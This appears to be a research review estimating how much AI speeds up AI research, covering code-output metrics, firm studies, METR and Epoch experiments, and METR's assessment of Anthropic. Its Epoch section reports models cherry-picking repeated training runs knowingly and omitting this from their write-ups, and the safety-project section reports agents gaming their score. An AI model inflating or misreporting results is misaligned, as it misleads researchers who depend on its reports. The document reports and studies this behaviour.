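The formula also builds in one particular answer to how well code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$. At zero, extra code is useless without more of the rest. At high values the two are like butter and margarine, and plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. Cobb–Douglas sets $\sigma$ at 1. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, so Kwa tried a range of them, assuming that researchers divide their time in the best possible way:

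| Elasticity | Code per hour | Share of time spent coding now | Other work done | Labour speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 1.93x | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 1.66x | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 1x | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 0.34x | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 0.10x | 3.07x |

The fourth column follows from the third. Researchers who spend 83% of their time on other work, up from 50%, do 83/50 = 1.66 times as much of it.

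The last column barely moves because the 8x is already known. If code and other work are complements (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers move time away from coding. To merge 8 times as much code in a third of the time, they must be producing about 23 times as much per hour. They use the time this frees to do 1.66 times as much other work. At this elasticity and with equal weights, the labour speedup is the harmonic mean of the two increases:

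$$U = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{1.66}} \approx 2.75$$

If coding and other work are substitutes (an elasticity of 2), researchers spend nearly all their time coding. They do only a third as much other work, but the extra code makes up for most of the loss. The hourly speedup in coding can also be much smaller, because longer coding hours account for part of the 8x. These differences happen to cancel out.

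The cancellation is partly luck, because Kwa shows that it is most exact when code output has risen by a factor of $e^2$ (about 7.4), which is close to the 8x Anthropic reported. If Anthropic had reported 30x, the same method would give a speedup from 3.5x to 8.5x as the elasticity went from 0.5 to 2. So if the company's code output keeps growing, future counts will give less precise estimates of the labour speedup.

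Kwa also uses the table to rule out very low elasticities. At an elasticity of 0.3, researchers would spend 3.5% of their time coding, which seems too little. At zero, the amount of code could at most double, however much faster coding became, because researchers would have no use for more.

To allow for AI helping most with the code that matters least, Kwa also divides code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes that the high-stakes speedup is the cube root of the low-stakes one. If coding time used to be split evenly between the two, an 8x rise in lines of code implies speedups of about 23x for low-stakes code and 2.8x for high-stakes code, and the labour speedup falls to about 2.5x. It ranges from 2.33x to 2.66x across the mixes Kwa considers plausible.

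### Longer code, barely useful code and misspent time

All of these results assume that a line of code in 2026 is equal to a line in 2024. Kwa thinks three problems with this assumption could plausibly bring the labour speedup below 2x.

AI may write more lines of code than people do for the same task. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial completed tasks both with and without AI allowed, and Kwa finds that they added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines on average when they could use it (95% confidence interval). Dividing the 8x by these bounds leaves 6.6x and 3.1x, which the simple formula converts to labour speedups of about 2.6x and 1.8x. With a central figure of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, the version of the formula with two kinds of code gives a speedup of 1.84x to 2.08x.

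The trial tested much older models, so the right correction for 2026 could be outside this range. Kwa argues that wordy code explains only part of the rise. By late 2025, when output was 2.5x, AI was already writing most of the code, and later models do not seem much wordier, so the growth from 2.5x to 8x must come mostly from something else. Even if the first 2.5x were all padding, a 3.2x rise would remain, which implies a labour speedup of 1.8x. The argument is weaker if researchers now have so much code that they no longer read it, because they would not notice it getting longer.

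Some of the new code may do things that hardly matter. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The formulas already allow for some of this, since each extra unit of code adds less value than the one before. Such code must also have some minimum value if people choose their tasks sensibly. Most people at METR get less than a 25x speedup on it, so they would do better to write ordinary code by hand unless the low-value code is worth at least 1/25 (4%) as much as ordinary code.

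Writing code with AI is often fun, and Kwa thinks researchers may do more of it than is good for their research. This is a serious problem because the method depends on researchers dividing their time well. It treats the amount of code they wrote as evidence that the code was worth writing. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, AI makes coding 8 times as fast, and researchers still spend half their time coding because they enjoy it. They do no more of their other work than before, so the labour speedup is the harmonic mean of 8 and 1, which is 1.78x. Yet they merge as many lines of code as in the 2.75x case.

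Changes in who contributes could also distort the count, because Anthropic divides by everyone who merged any code in the past twelve months. If salespeople have started to code a little, they lower the average, and if occasional contributors have dropped out, the average rises without anyone doing more. Kwa doubts that this effect is large.

Nate Rush, who worked on METR's 2025 trial, puts more weight on these problems. In a comment published with Kwa's analysis, Rush agrees that a 2x speedup for a single researcher is plausible but thinks Kwa has changed his mind too much because of one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the 8x falls to around 2.5x or a little more, and the simple formula then gives a labour speedup of about 1.6x. Rush is also less sure than Kwa that the choice of population is harmless.

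Rush's corrections are guesses, but modest ones. A factor of 1.5 for length is well inside the interval from the trial, and when METR looked at eight of its own staff's pull requests, more than three would not have existed without AI. By the simple formula, the labour speedup would fall from 2.8x to 2x if Anthropic's count were twice too high, and to 1.5x if it were about 3.6 times too high. Kwa concludes that the speedup is probably above 2x, with 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate. That seems somewhat too confident, since two ordinary corrections are enough to bring it below 2x. The count is hard to reconcile with no speedup at all, but it is consistent with both 1.5x and 3x. Any figure in this range is also compatible with Anthropic's statement that its overall pace had not doubled, since that pace also depends on computing power.

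### Code and finished work at 718 firms

Anthropic published a count of code but no count of finished work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has both for 718 firms. Its data come from Jellyfish, which helps companies keep track of their engineering teams. They cover about 700,000 workers and 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, calendar entries, and tasks opened and closed in Jira.

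Chen and Stratton, two economists at Harvard, used *staggered difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in output at firms that adopted AI with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted it. This helps separate the effect of AI from other changes at the time. For example, if code output rises by 40% at a firm after it adopts agents, and by 10% over the same months at firms without them, the estimated effect is the difference, 30 percentage points. "Staggered" means that firms adopt at different times, so a late adopter can serve as a comparison for an early one until it adopts too.

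The method works only if early adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption is close to accidental because it depends on how long a firm spends on security checks, legal approval and small pilots. That is plausible, but a firm that finishes these steps quickly may be better run in other ways, and the method can't fully rule this out.

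They estimate separate effects for *assistants* (code completion and chat) and for *agents*:

| | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished work | Small, could be zero | Small, could be zero; above 12% ruled out |

The effect of assistants is statistically significant only for commits, while all three effects of agents on code are significant. The percentages are lower than in many other studies, probably because they cover whole firms, including engineers who never used the tools their employer bought.

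Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues and resolved epics. An issue is a piece of work that the team closes once the code is in use, and an epic is an entire project or feature. Neither count rose by a statistically significant amount. The top of the plausible range is a 12% increase, so the data are consistent with no growth in finished work, or with growth about half as large as that in pull requests, but not with growth as large as that in pull requests.

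The count of issues would miss a productivity gain if each issue had become bigger. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time. A firm could also have taken the gain by employing fewer engineers. They found no significant change in the number of engineers, but the estimate is imprecise. It rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, and a firm that kept its output steady with 13.8% fewer engineers would be getting 16% more from each.

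These numbers come from the August 2026 version of the paper. Chen and Stratton revised it on 14 November with new data that run to August 2026 and cover 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

### Code review as a bottleneck

Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, pull request reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision. They conclude that review kept the extra code from resulting in more software.

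A hypothetical example shows how a team can write more code but merge less. The team opens 40 pull requests a week and has 40 hours to review them, at an hour each. Agents increase the number of pull requests by 23%, to about 49, but their code is slightly harder to check, so each review now takes 66 minutes. The team can then merge only about 36 a week, and the review queue grows by about 13 a week.

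In practice the team would move people from writing to reviewing, or check less carefully. If it checks less carefully, the amount of merged code goes up, but some faults appear later. So even counts of merged code, which seem safer than counts of written code, are hard to compare across a period in which review has changed.

Anthropic ran into the same bottleneck and now has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It does not say how much less time its engineers now spend on each change.

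*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company whose management told staff to use AI to double their productivity. Human attention and judgment were the bottleneck there too, but it eased, and the target eventually came within reach. The study attributes this more to growing use of the tools and new review practices than to management's order.

### From lines of code to releases

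Review is one of several steps between writing code and releasing a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the effect of AI at six of these steps, using public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, supplied data on who used its AI tools and when.

Each developer who adopted a tool was matched with another who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and had also made a pull request, but exactly one year earlier. People tend to try new tools when they are about to do a lot of coding, so a comparison with less active developers would make any tool look good. The comparison developers come from a year earlier because many of those who seem not to use AI today may be using it in private, which was less likely then.

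The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimentation had ended. "Autocomplete" means the 2022 version of GitHub Copilot, and "interactive agents" means agents that a developer supervises while the agents work.

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +981% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +288% |
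| Commits | +36% | +109% | +199% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +146% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +49% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +29% |

These developers changed 741% more lines of code, or 8.4 times as many, which is close to Anthropic's 8x. They put out 20% more releases, which are packaged versions of the software for people to use.

Longer code can explain some of the drop between lines and files, but it does not by itself increase the number of commits, pull requests or releases. Developers might be splitting the same work into more pieces, which would raise the numbers in the middle of the table and hide some of the decline, but Demirer and colleagues found that the average commit did not get smaller.

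They also repeated the analysis with two tools that involve no AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, were busier for a few weeks and then returned to normal. Those who adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any machine, ended up with 23% more commits. If people adopting tools at busy times accounts for at most 23%, a large part of the 109% for agents is a real effect. The check gives weaker support for an effect on releases, where the effect of AI is only 20%.

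MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes the study with larger, cumulative figures of 180% for coding activity, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. These add up the effects of successive generations of tools, including agents that work unsupervised. The effects come from different groups of developers, so the totals do not track the same people through all the generations. The 30% for releases includes no effect from unsupervised agents, because they cannot publish a release by themselves.

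The percentages are averages of each developer's own change, so occasional programmers count as much as full-time ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average change is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Interactive agents increased commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. The gain at a company of full-time engineers should therefore be closer to 62%, and the change in its total commits is not directly comparable with the percentages in the table.

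The estimate for releases is the least reliable. It leaves out most developers, because they had released nothing in the weeks before adoption. It also ranges from 29% for Claude Code to about 1% for GitHub's own agent and zero for OpenAI's Codex, and the last two could be due to chance. The count of releases may also understate how many new features users are getting, because if pull requests rise by 65% and releases by 20%, the average release holds more changes.

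Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each step combines the previous step's output with human effort. They fit it to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines, and get an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.25. At that value, with the weights they estimate, unlimited code would raise output at the next step by at most 59%. Files rose by 187% with interactive agents, so the agents must also be helping with later steps. The bottleneck seems to be moving towards the finished product as the tools improve, and the gap between code and releases may narrow.

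An elasticity of 0.25 is below the range Kwa thinks possible for Anthropic, which starts at 0.5, but the two estimates measure slightly different things. Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at each step fixed, while Kwa lets researchers put the time they save into other work. This difference matters because, with an elasticity of 0.25, coding as half of the job and no change in the amount of other work, 8x code would give a labour speedup of only 1.26x. The speedup at Anthropic therefore depends on whether its researchers have used the time they save on coding to do more of their other work, rather than to direct more agents.

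The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google's store began a modest recovery after a long decline. But Demirer and colleagues found that total use of each month's new releases, over their first three months, did not increase on any of these stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

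Either many of the additional apps are not very good, or people have only so much time to find and try new ones. The data don't show which explanation is right. The second would not count against AI as a research tool, since a research result does not need millions of users. Most commercial software is also missing from the data, because companies build much of it for their own use or sell it directly to other businesses.

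### Merged pull requests at Microsoft

The 2026 rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI at Microsoft provides better evidence about full-time engineers. Both tools are command-line agents that engineers direct by typing instructions. Murphy-Hill and colleagues could see exactly who used them and when, whereas outside researchers have to infer this from traces in public code.

The study compared engineers who used one of the agents between 5 and 11 January 2026 (the adopters) with a *synthetic control*, an estimate of how many pull requests they would have merged without the agents. To build it, the researchers divided engineers who never used the agents into ten groups and combined the groups' records into a series that tracked the adopters' merged pull requests over the 15 months before the rollout. They then continued this series to the end of April. The adopters merged 24% more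 pull requests than the series predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

To check whether the adopters would have had a busier spring anyway, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. The estimated effect was −1%, with an interval that includes zero, so the two groups were not already diverging. This check can't rule out another cause that began in January and affected mainly the adopters, such as a product launch.

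The gain did not clearly fade. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, and the difference could be due to chance. An earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor found a gain that disappeared by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest the results differ because the newer agents are better, and because the average for a whole project falls as less enthusiastic people join in.

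Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat this pattern as an association, because a week full of meetings leaves little time for either the agent or pull requests, and a week of simple coding tasks is good for both. The two would therefore rise and fall together even if the agent had no effect.

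The 24% gain in merged pull requests at Microsoft is close to the 23% that Chen and Stratton found for pull requests after firms adopted agents. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from earlier tools. It also counts only pull requests that passed review. But a merged pull request may still be small, unimportant or a repair to an earlier one, and some engineers said they now made changes they would never have attempted before. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not measure quality or finished products, and they work for a company that sells one of the two agents.

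Anthropic's 8x is an outlier compared with the results of these studies, mostly because it is measured in different units. Among the GitHub developers, lines grew about eightfold while pull requests grew by 65%. Anthropic did not publish its pull request counts in the same form. Its engineers also had stronger models than anyone in the other studies, and probably used them more.

### What would make a code count informative about research

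A count of code can be evidence about research if it comes with a few other measurements. An AI company could make most of these from records it already has.

To measure how much research has sped up, a count of merged code would have to separate research from the rest of the business. Anthropic also builds products, including Claude Code, and an increase in product code may earn money without making the next model better. Kwa acknowledges that research has sped up less than the estimate suggests if the extra code comes mainly from people in other jobs. Publishing the median alongside the average would show whether a few people with many agents account for the rise.

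The company could measure wordiness by taking samples of code from 2024 and 2026, having a model delete every line it can without changing what the code does, and comparing how much is left. If 80% of the old code and 40% of the new code remained, the 8x figure would become 4x. The company could also check how much of the code anyone still uses a month later, which would give a rough idea of how much was barely useful.

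The number of pull requests can rise even if the same people aren't getting more done in the same time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* tests four such explanations for the increase at its company: splitting work into smaller pieces, a shift to other kinds of change, longer working hours, and repairs to faults that AI had introduced.

Time records would help most with Kwa's calculation, because a count of lines doesn't show how much time researchers spend coding. If they used to code for half of their time and now do so for a quarter, an 8x rise in code means they produce 16 times as much per hour and spend the freed quarter on something else. If they still code for half of their time, they spend no more time on other work than before, and the labour speedup depends heavily on how far code can substitute for that work.

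Finally, the company could measure what the code led to, as Demirer and colleagues did. In AI research, that means counting how many experiments staff ran with the code, how many gave a clear answer, and how many of those answers changed how the company trains its models. If lines of code rose eightfold, experiments threefold and useful answers by 50%, the 50% rise would be the closest measure of the gain in research. Anthropic says its staff now generate far more ideas, tools and simulations than it has the capacity to pursue, which suggests that gains in its research shrink at later stages, much as they do in software.

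## Experiments on research tasks

In November 2026 METR published a pilot study in which all the participants tried to speed up the same script for *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of data. Researchers' progress is easier to see on a task like this, where everyone works on the same problem and a computer can score the result. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active human time.

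### A newer model against an older one

In a METR pilot, people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speedup of about 1.8x. METR published the pilot as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts.

The 1.8x is Fable 5's speedup over Opus 4.6, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.84x from METR's 2025 trial, which compared AI with no AI. Calculating Fable 5's speedup over no AI would require knowing how much Opus 4.6 helps on this task. If Opus 4.6 alone halves the time, Fable 5 gives 3.6x. If Opus 4.6 slows people down as much as the tools of early 2025 slowed METR's developers, Fable 5 gives only about 1.5x. Adding a third group working without AI would make it possible to measure the speedup directly, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity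 Experiment Design* that many developers now refuse to join such a group.

Using a fixed task avoids the problem of withheld tasks that undermined METR's second trial, and counting only active human time gives a clear rule for periods when an agent works alone. But 4.4 active hours may be spread over a much longer day, so the result is weak evidence of how soon the work is finished, which also affects the overall pace of research.

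The speedup also depends on the performance level at which the two groups are compared. Suppose a script initially takes 100 minutes to run. People using the older model cut this to 50 minutes after four hours of work and to 45 after eight. People using the newer model reach 50 minutes after three hours and 45 after 4.4. The speedup is 1.3x at the first level and 1.8x at the second, because the older model's users spent half their time cutting the last five minutes of runtime. Optimization often slows down once the easy improvements are gone.

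Different people used each model, so differences in their skill add noise that METR's earlier trials largely avoided. The experiment also covers only one task, with a result that can be timed, so the method is likely to be more widely useful than the figure it produced.

### Tests of AI working alone

Most other experiments on research tasks test AI agents doing the whole task alone, so they are only indirect evidence of how much AI assistance helps researchers. An agent that fails to complete a project may still save a researcher weeks on parts of it, and a completed project may save little time if someone has to check everything the agent did.

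*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards applied to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. That score is hard to convert into time saved, because the saving depends on how long a person spends checking and repairing the work. If a job takes a person ten hours, and checking and repairing the agent's version takes six, the speedup is 1.7x. If the person checks it for three hours, gives up and starts again, the job takes 13 hours and the speedup is 0.77x. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees.

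### Two research questions that agents could not answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike what it was trained on. The agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the results in detail.

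Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credit, computing power for experiments and full web access. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had to fix one bug in the agent software, but the agents did the rest of the engineering themselves. This surprised the study's collaborators, since 9 of the 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

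The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with hypotheses similar to the authors' first ideas, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets that could not have settled the question. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the authors later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents used less than half of their model credit.

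The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, some were coauthors of the study, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Such bias could have lowered the scores, but it is unlikely to have made reviewers rate good papers as bad. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and the agents' own AI reviewer did not accept either one in any round of revision. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. Two questions are still too few to estimate a success rate.

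A researcher working alongside the agent might have prevented some of these failures with a short message saying that the dataset was too small. The experiment did not allow this, so it probably understates what the two could do together. As a rough example, if engineering takes six weeks of a ten-week project and agents did all of it without supervision, the researcher would finish in four weeks of work, a speedup of 2.5x. If directing and checking the agents took the researcher a week and a half, the speedup would be 1.8x. Either speedup would be possible even if agents could not produce an acceptable paper on their own.

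### Reinventing a training method

The agents did badly on Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, even though it had a numerical score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked two models to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and Epoch cut off their internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time.

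GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and comparing scores after similar training time reduced the figure to 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying methods the model already had access to. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models' write-ups overstated their results. The models repeated nearly identical training runs and picked good scores, even though their transcripts show that they recognized this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up left out the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. For example, if a method does nothing and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. A researcher who trusted that score could waste weeks building on a useless method, so estimates of the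 time an agent saves must subtract the time needed to check its work.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, also failed to match the SDPO paper's results, although they had probably been trained on the paper. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and stopped after several failed experiments. The models therefore faced obstacles beyond coming up with the idea.

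Matching SDPO is a high bar, though, because researchers try many ideas that fail and publish the ones that work. Epoch compared each agent's attempt with one published success, not with what a typical researcher would have found using the same computing power. The result is good evidence that these models could not replace SDPO's inventors. It is much weaker evidence about how the models compare with an average researcher, and it does not measure how much they would have helped the inventors.

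### Anthropic's results on optimization and research judgment

Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI that builds AI gives far more favorable results. Anthropic runs a test on each new model that is much like the task in METR's pilot. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

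These multiples measure how much faster the code runs. If the original code takes 52 minutes to run, the human version takes 13 minutes and Claude's takes one, but that does not mean Claude makes a researcher 13 times as productive. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it should not be read as a speedup of real training. Within a year, Claude's result on this task went from slightly below what a human achieved in about half a day to far above it. METR's pilot is more informative about assistance because it measures the hours of human work saved.

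Anthropic also tested research judgment, using real sessions in which its researchers used Claude to investigate problems. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's actual step. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. With 129 cases, sampling error alone gives the 64% figure a range of roughly 56% to 72%.

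Because Anthropic picked moments at which the researcher had gone wrong, even an adviser no better than the researcher would be expected to win more than half the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's step had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Combining the two rates gives an idea of how the model would do overall. If one step in ten is a detour, its suggestion would win in

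$$0.1 \times 64\% + 0.9 \times 20\% = 24.4\%$$

of cases. It would reach 50% only if about two thirds of all steps were detours. Neither set of moments is a random sample, so this is only a rough guide, and a Claude judge may also favor Claude's way of putting things. Anthropic itself says the test is not a like-for-like comparison and uses it mainly to track improvement between models. A second opinion could still be useful to a researcher who can tell good suggestions from bad ones, but nobody in this test carried out the suggestions to see whether they worked.

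### The April 2026 safety project

Anthropic's strongest example of AI doing research concerns an alignment problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this by having a weak model teach a strong one, and asking how much of the strong model's ability survives the poor teaching. They measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

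$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model after weak teaching} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model taught with correct answers} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60% on a test and the strong model would score 80% after learning from correct answers, a PGR of 0.23 means the strong model scores 64.6% after learning from the teacher. A PGR of 0.97 means it scores 79.4%.

To set the human baseline, two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work. They scored 0.23, using two small open models from the Qwen family. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem, each with its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction. According to The Decoder, they also shared a forum and could use a server that evaluated their methods. After five more days and a combined 800 hours, they scored 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

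The agents worked for 800 hours in total, much longer than the people. Two researchers working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh as many. This difference matters for comparing Claude with human researchers hour for hour. It matters less to an employer, because $22 an hour is cheap for research and the agents needed little supervision while they worked. However, the 800 hours do not include the time people spent choosing the problem and designing the scoring.

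The main weakness is that, as Anthropic acknowledges, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size it uses in its products. The Decoder described the results in its headline as vanishing in production. Anthropic also reports in the original paper that the agents found unexpected ways to raise their score without doing what the researchers intended. Recovering 97% of the gap in a test therefore does not mean that the method solves 97% of the safety problem.

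A follow-up in August 2026 did better on this point. Claude looked for ways to correct ten kinds of misaligned behavior, and the best methods still worked when Anthropic tested them on benchmarks it had withheld and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers. However, the 28 human safety researchers had at most eight hours, so the comparison is with a short human effort, not the months of work a research team would usually put in.

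### Why the results differ

The tasks differed much more than the models did, and the age of the models does not explain the pattern. Opus 4.6 succeeded at weak-to-strong supervision, while the newer Opus 4.8 failed at both questions that Kirgis and colleagues set.

| Task | What decided success | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | Running time and correctness checks | Four to eight hours of work | AI far ahead |
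| Weak-to-strong supervision | PGR | Two researchers for a week | AI far ahead |
| Inventing a training method | Gain over a strong baseline | A published invention | AI far behind |
| Two open research questions | Review by the original authors | Two conference submissions | AI far behind |

Agents do best when they can check their own progress easily and reliably. An agent trying to speed up code can make a change, time the code, and keep the change if it helps. It can repeat this hundreds of times with little judgment, because the timings show whether each change worked. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had no such measure of whether a dataset was large enough or an idea deserved another week, so they had to judge for themselves, and they did so badly.

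Epoch's test shows that a score to optimize is not enough for an agent to do well. Training runs are expensive and their scores vary by chance, so an agent gets fewer useful signals than it would from timing a script, and it can mistake luck for progress or present it as progress. Epoch also started from a strong baseline, which left less room for easy gains. The tests compared agents with different human standards, from half a day's work to a successful invention, which accounts for some of the contrast in the table. Anthropic ran both favorable tests on its own models, while outside researchers ran the unfavorable ones.

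METR's tests of newer models fit the same pattern. In September 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D. Two months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a wider set of results, including some from tasks that require judgment. In one of these tasks, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

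That failure matters particularly for alignment research. Anthropic concludes from its April project that automated research is already practical for problems with gradable outcomes, and that the bottleneck is moving to designing good tests. If so, progress will increasingly depend on work that METR found AI could not yet do well.

How much AI speeds up research overall depends on how much of the work has a checkable result. If AI makes the checkable work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speedup is 1.8x when half of the work is checkable and 5.3x when nine tenths is. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental, made by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which would put the checkable share closer to nine tenths. Kirgis and colleagues do not settle how much of the work of building the most advanced models involves open-ended questions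 and how much involves pursuing well-defined scores.

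## METR's assessment of the pace of AI development at Anthropic

Tests on single tasks can't show how much AI speeds up a whole company, because the overall speedup depends on how much of the company's work resembles those tasks. A more direct approach is to compare how fast the company's models are improving with how fast they improved before. METR did this at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded on November 5 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase.

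### What METR saw and what it could publish

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, headcount and AI use. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it relied on Anthropic's records and on what staff told it.

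Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact anything that was not already public. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose whether its findings depended on something Anthropic had redacted. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. The redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted this information because it could help other developers move faster.

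Even without redactions, the evidence might not have settled how fast AI development was moving at Anthropic. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain about what it showed overall.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. None of this clearly biases the estimate up or down. Anthropic had mixed interests, since fast progress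 impresses investors but also brings the company closer to its own risk threshold.

### How AECI turns benchmark scores into a pace

AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumes that the two together determine how well the model does:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(c - d)}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the benchmark the model gets right, $c$ is the model's capability, $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $k$ is how sharply results on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half of the benchmark right. Fitting $c$, $d$ and $k$ to all the known results at once makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks.

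METR then plotted each model's score against its launch date or, for models Anthropic never launched, the date when most Anthropic staff could start using them. The pace of progress is the slope of a line through these points, in index points per year.

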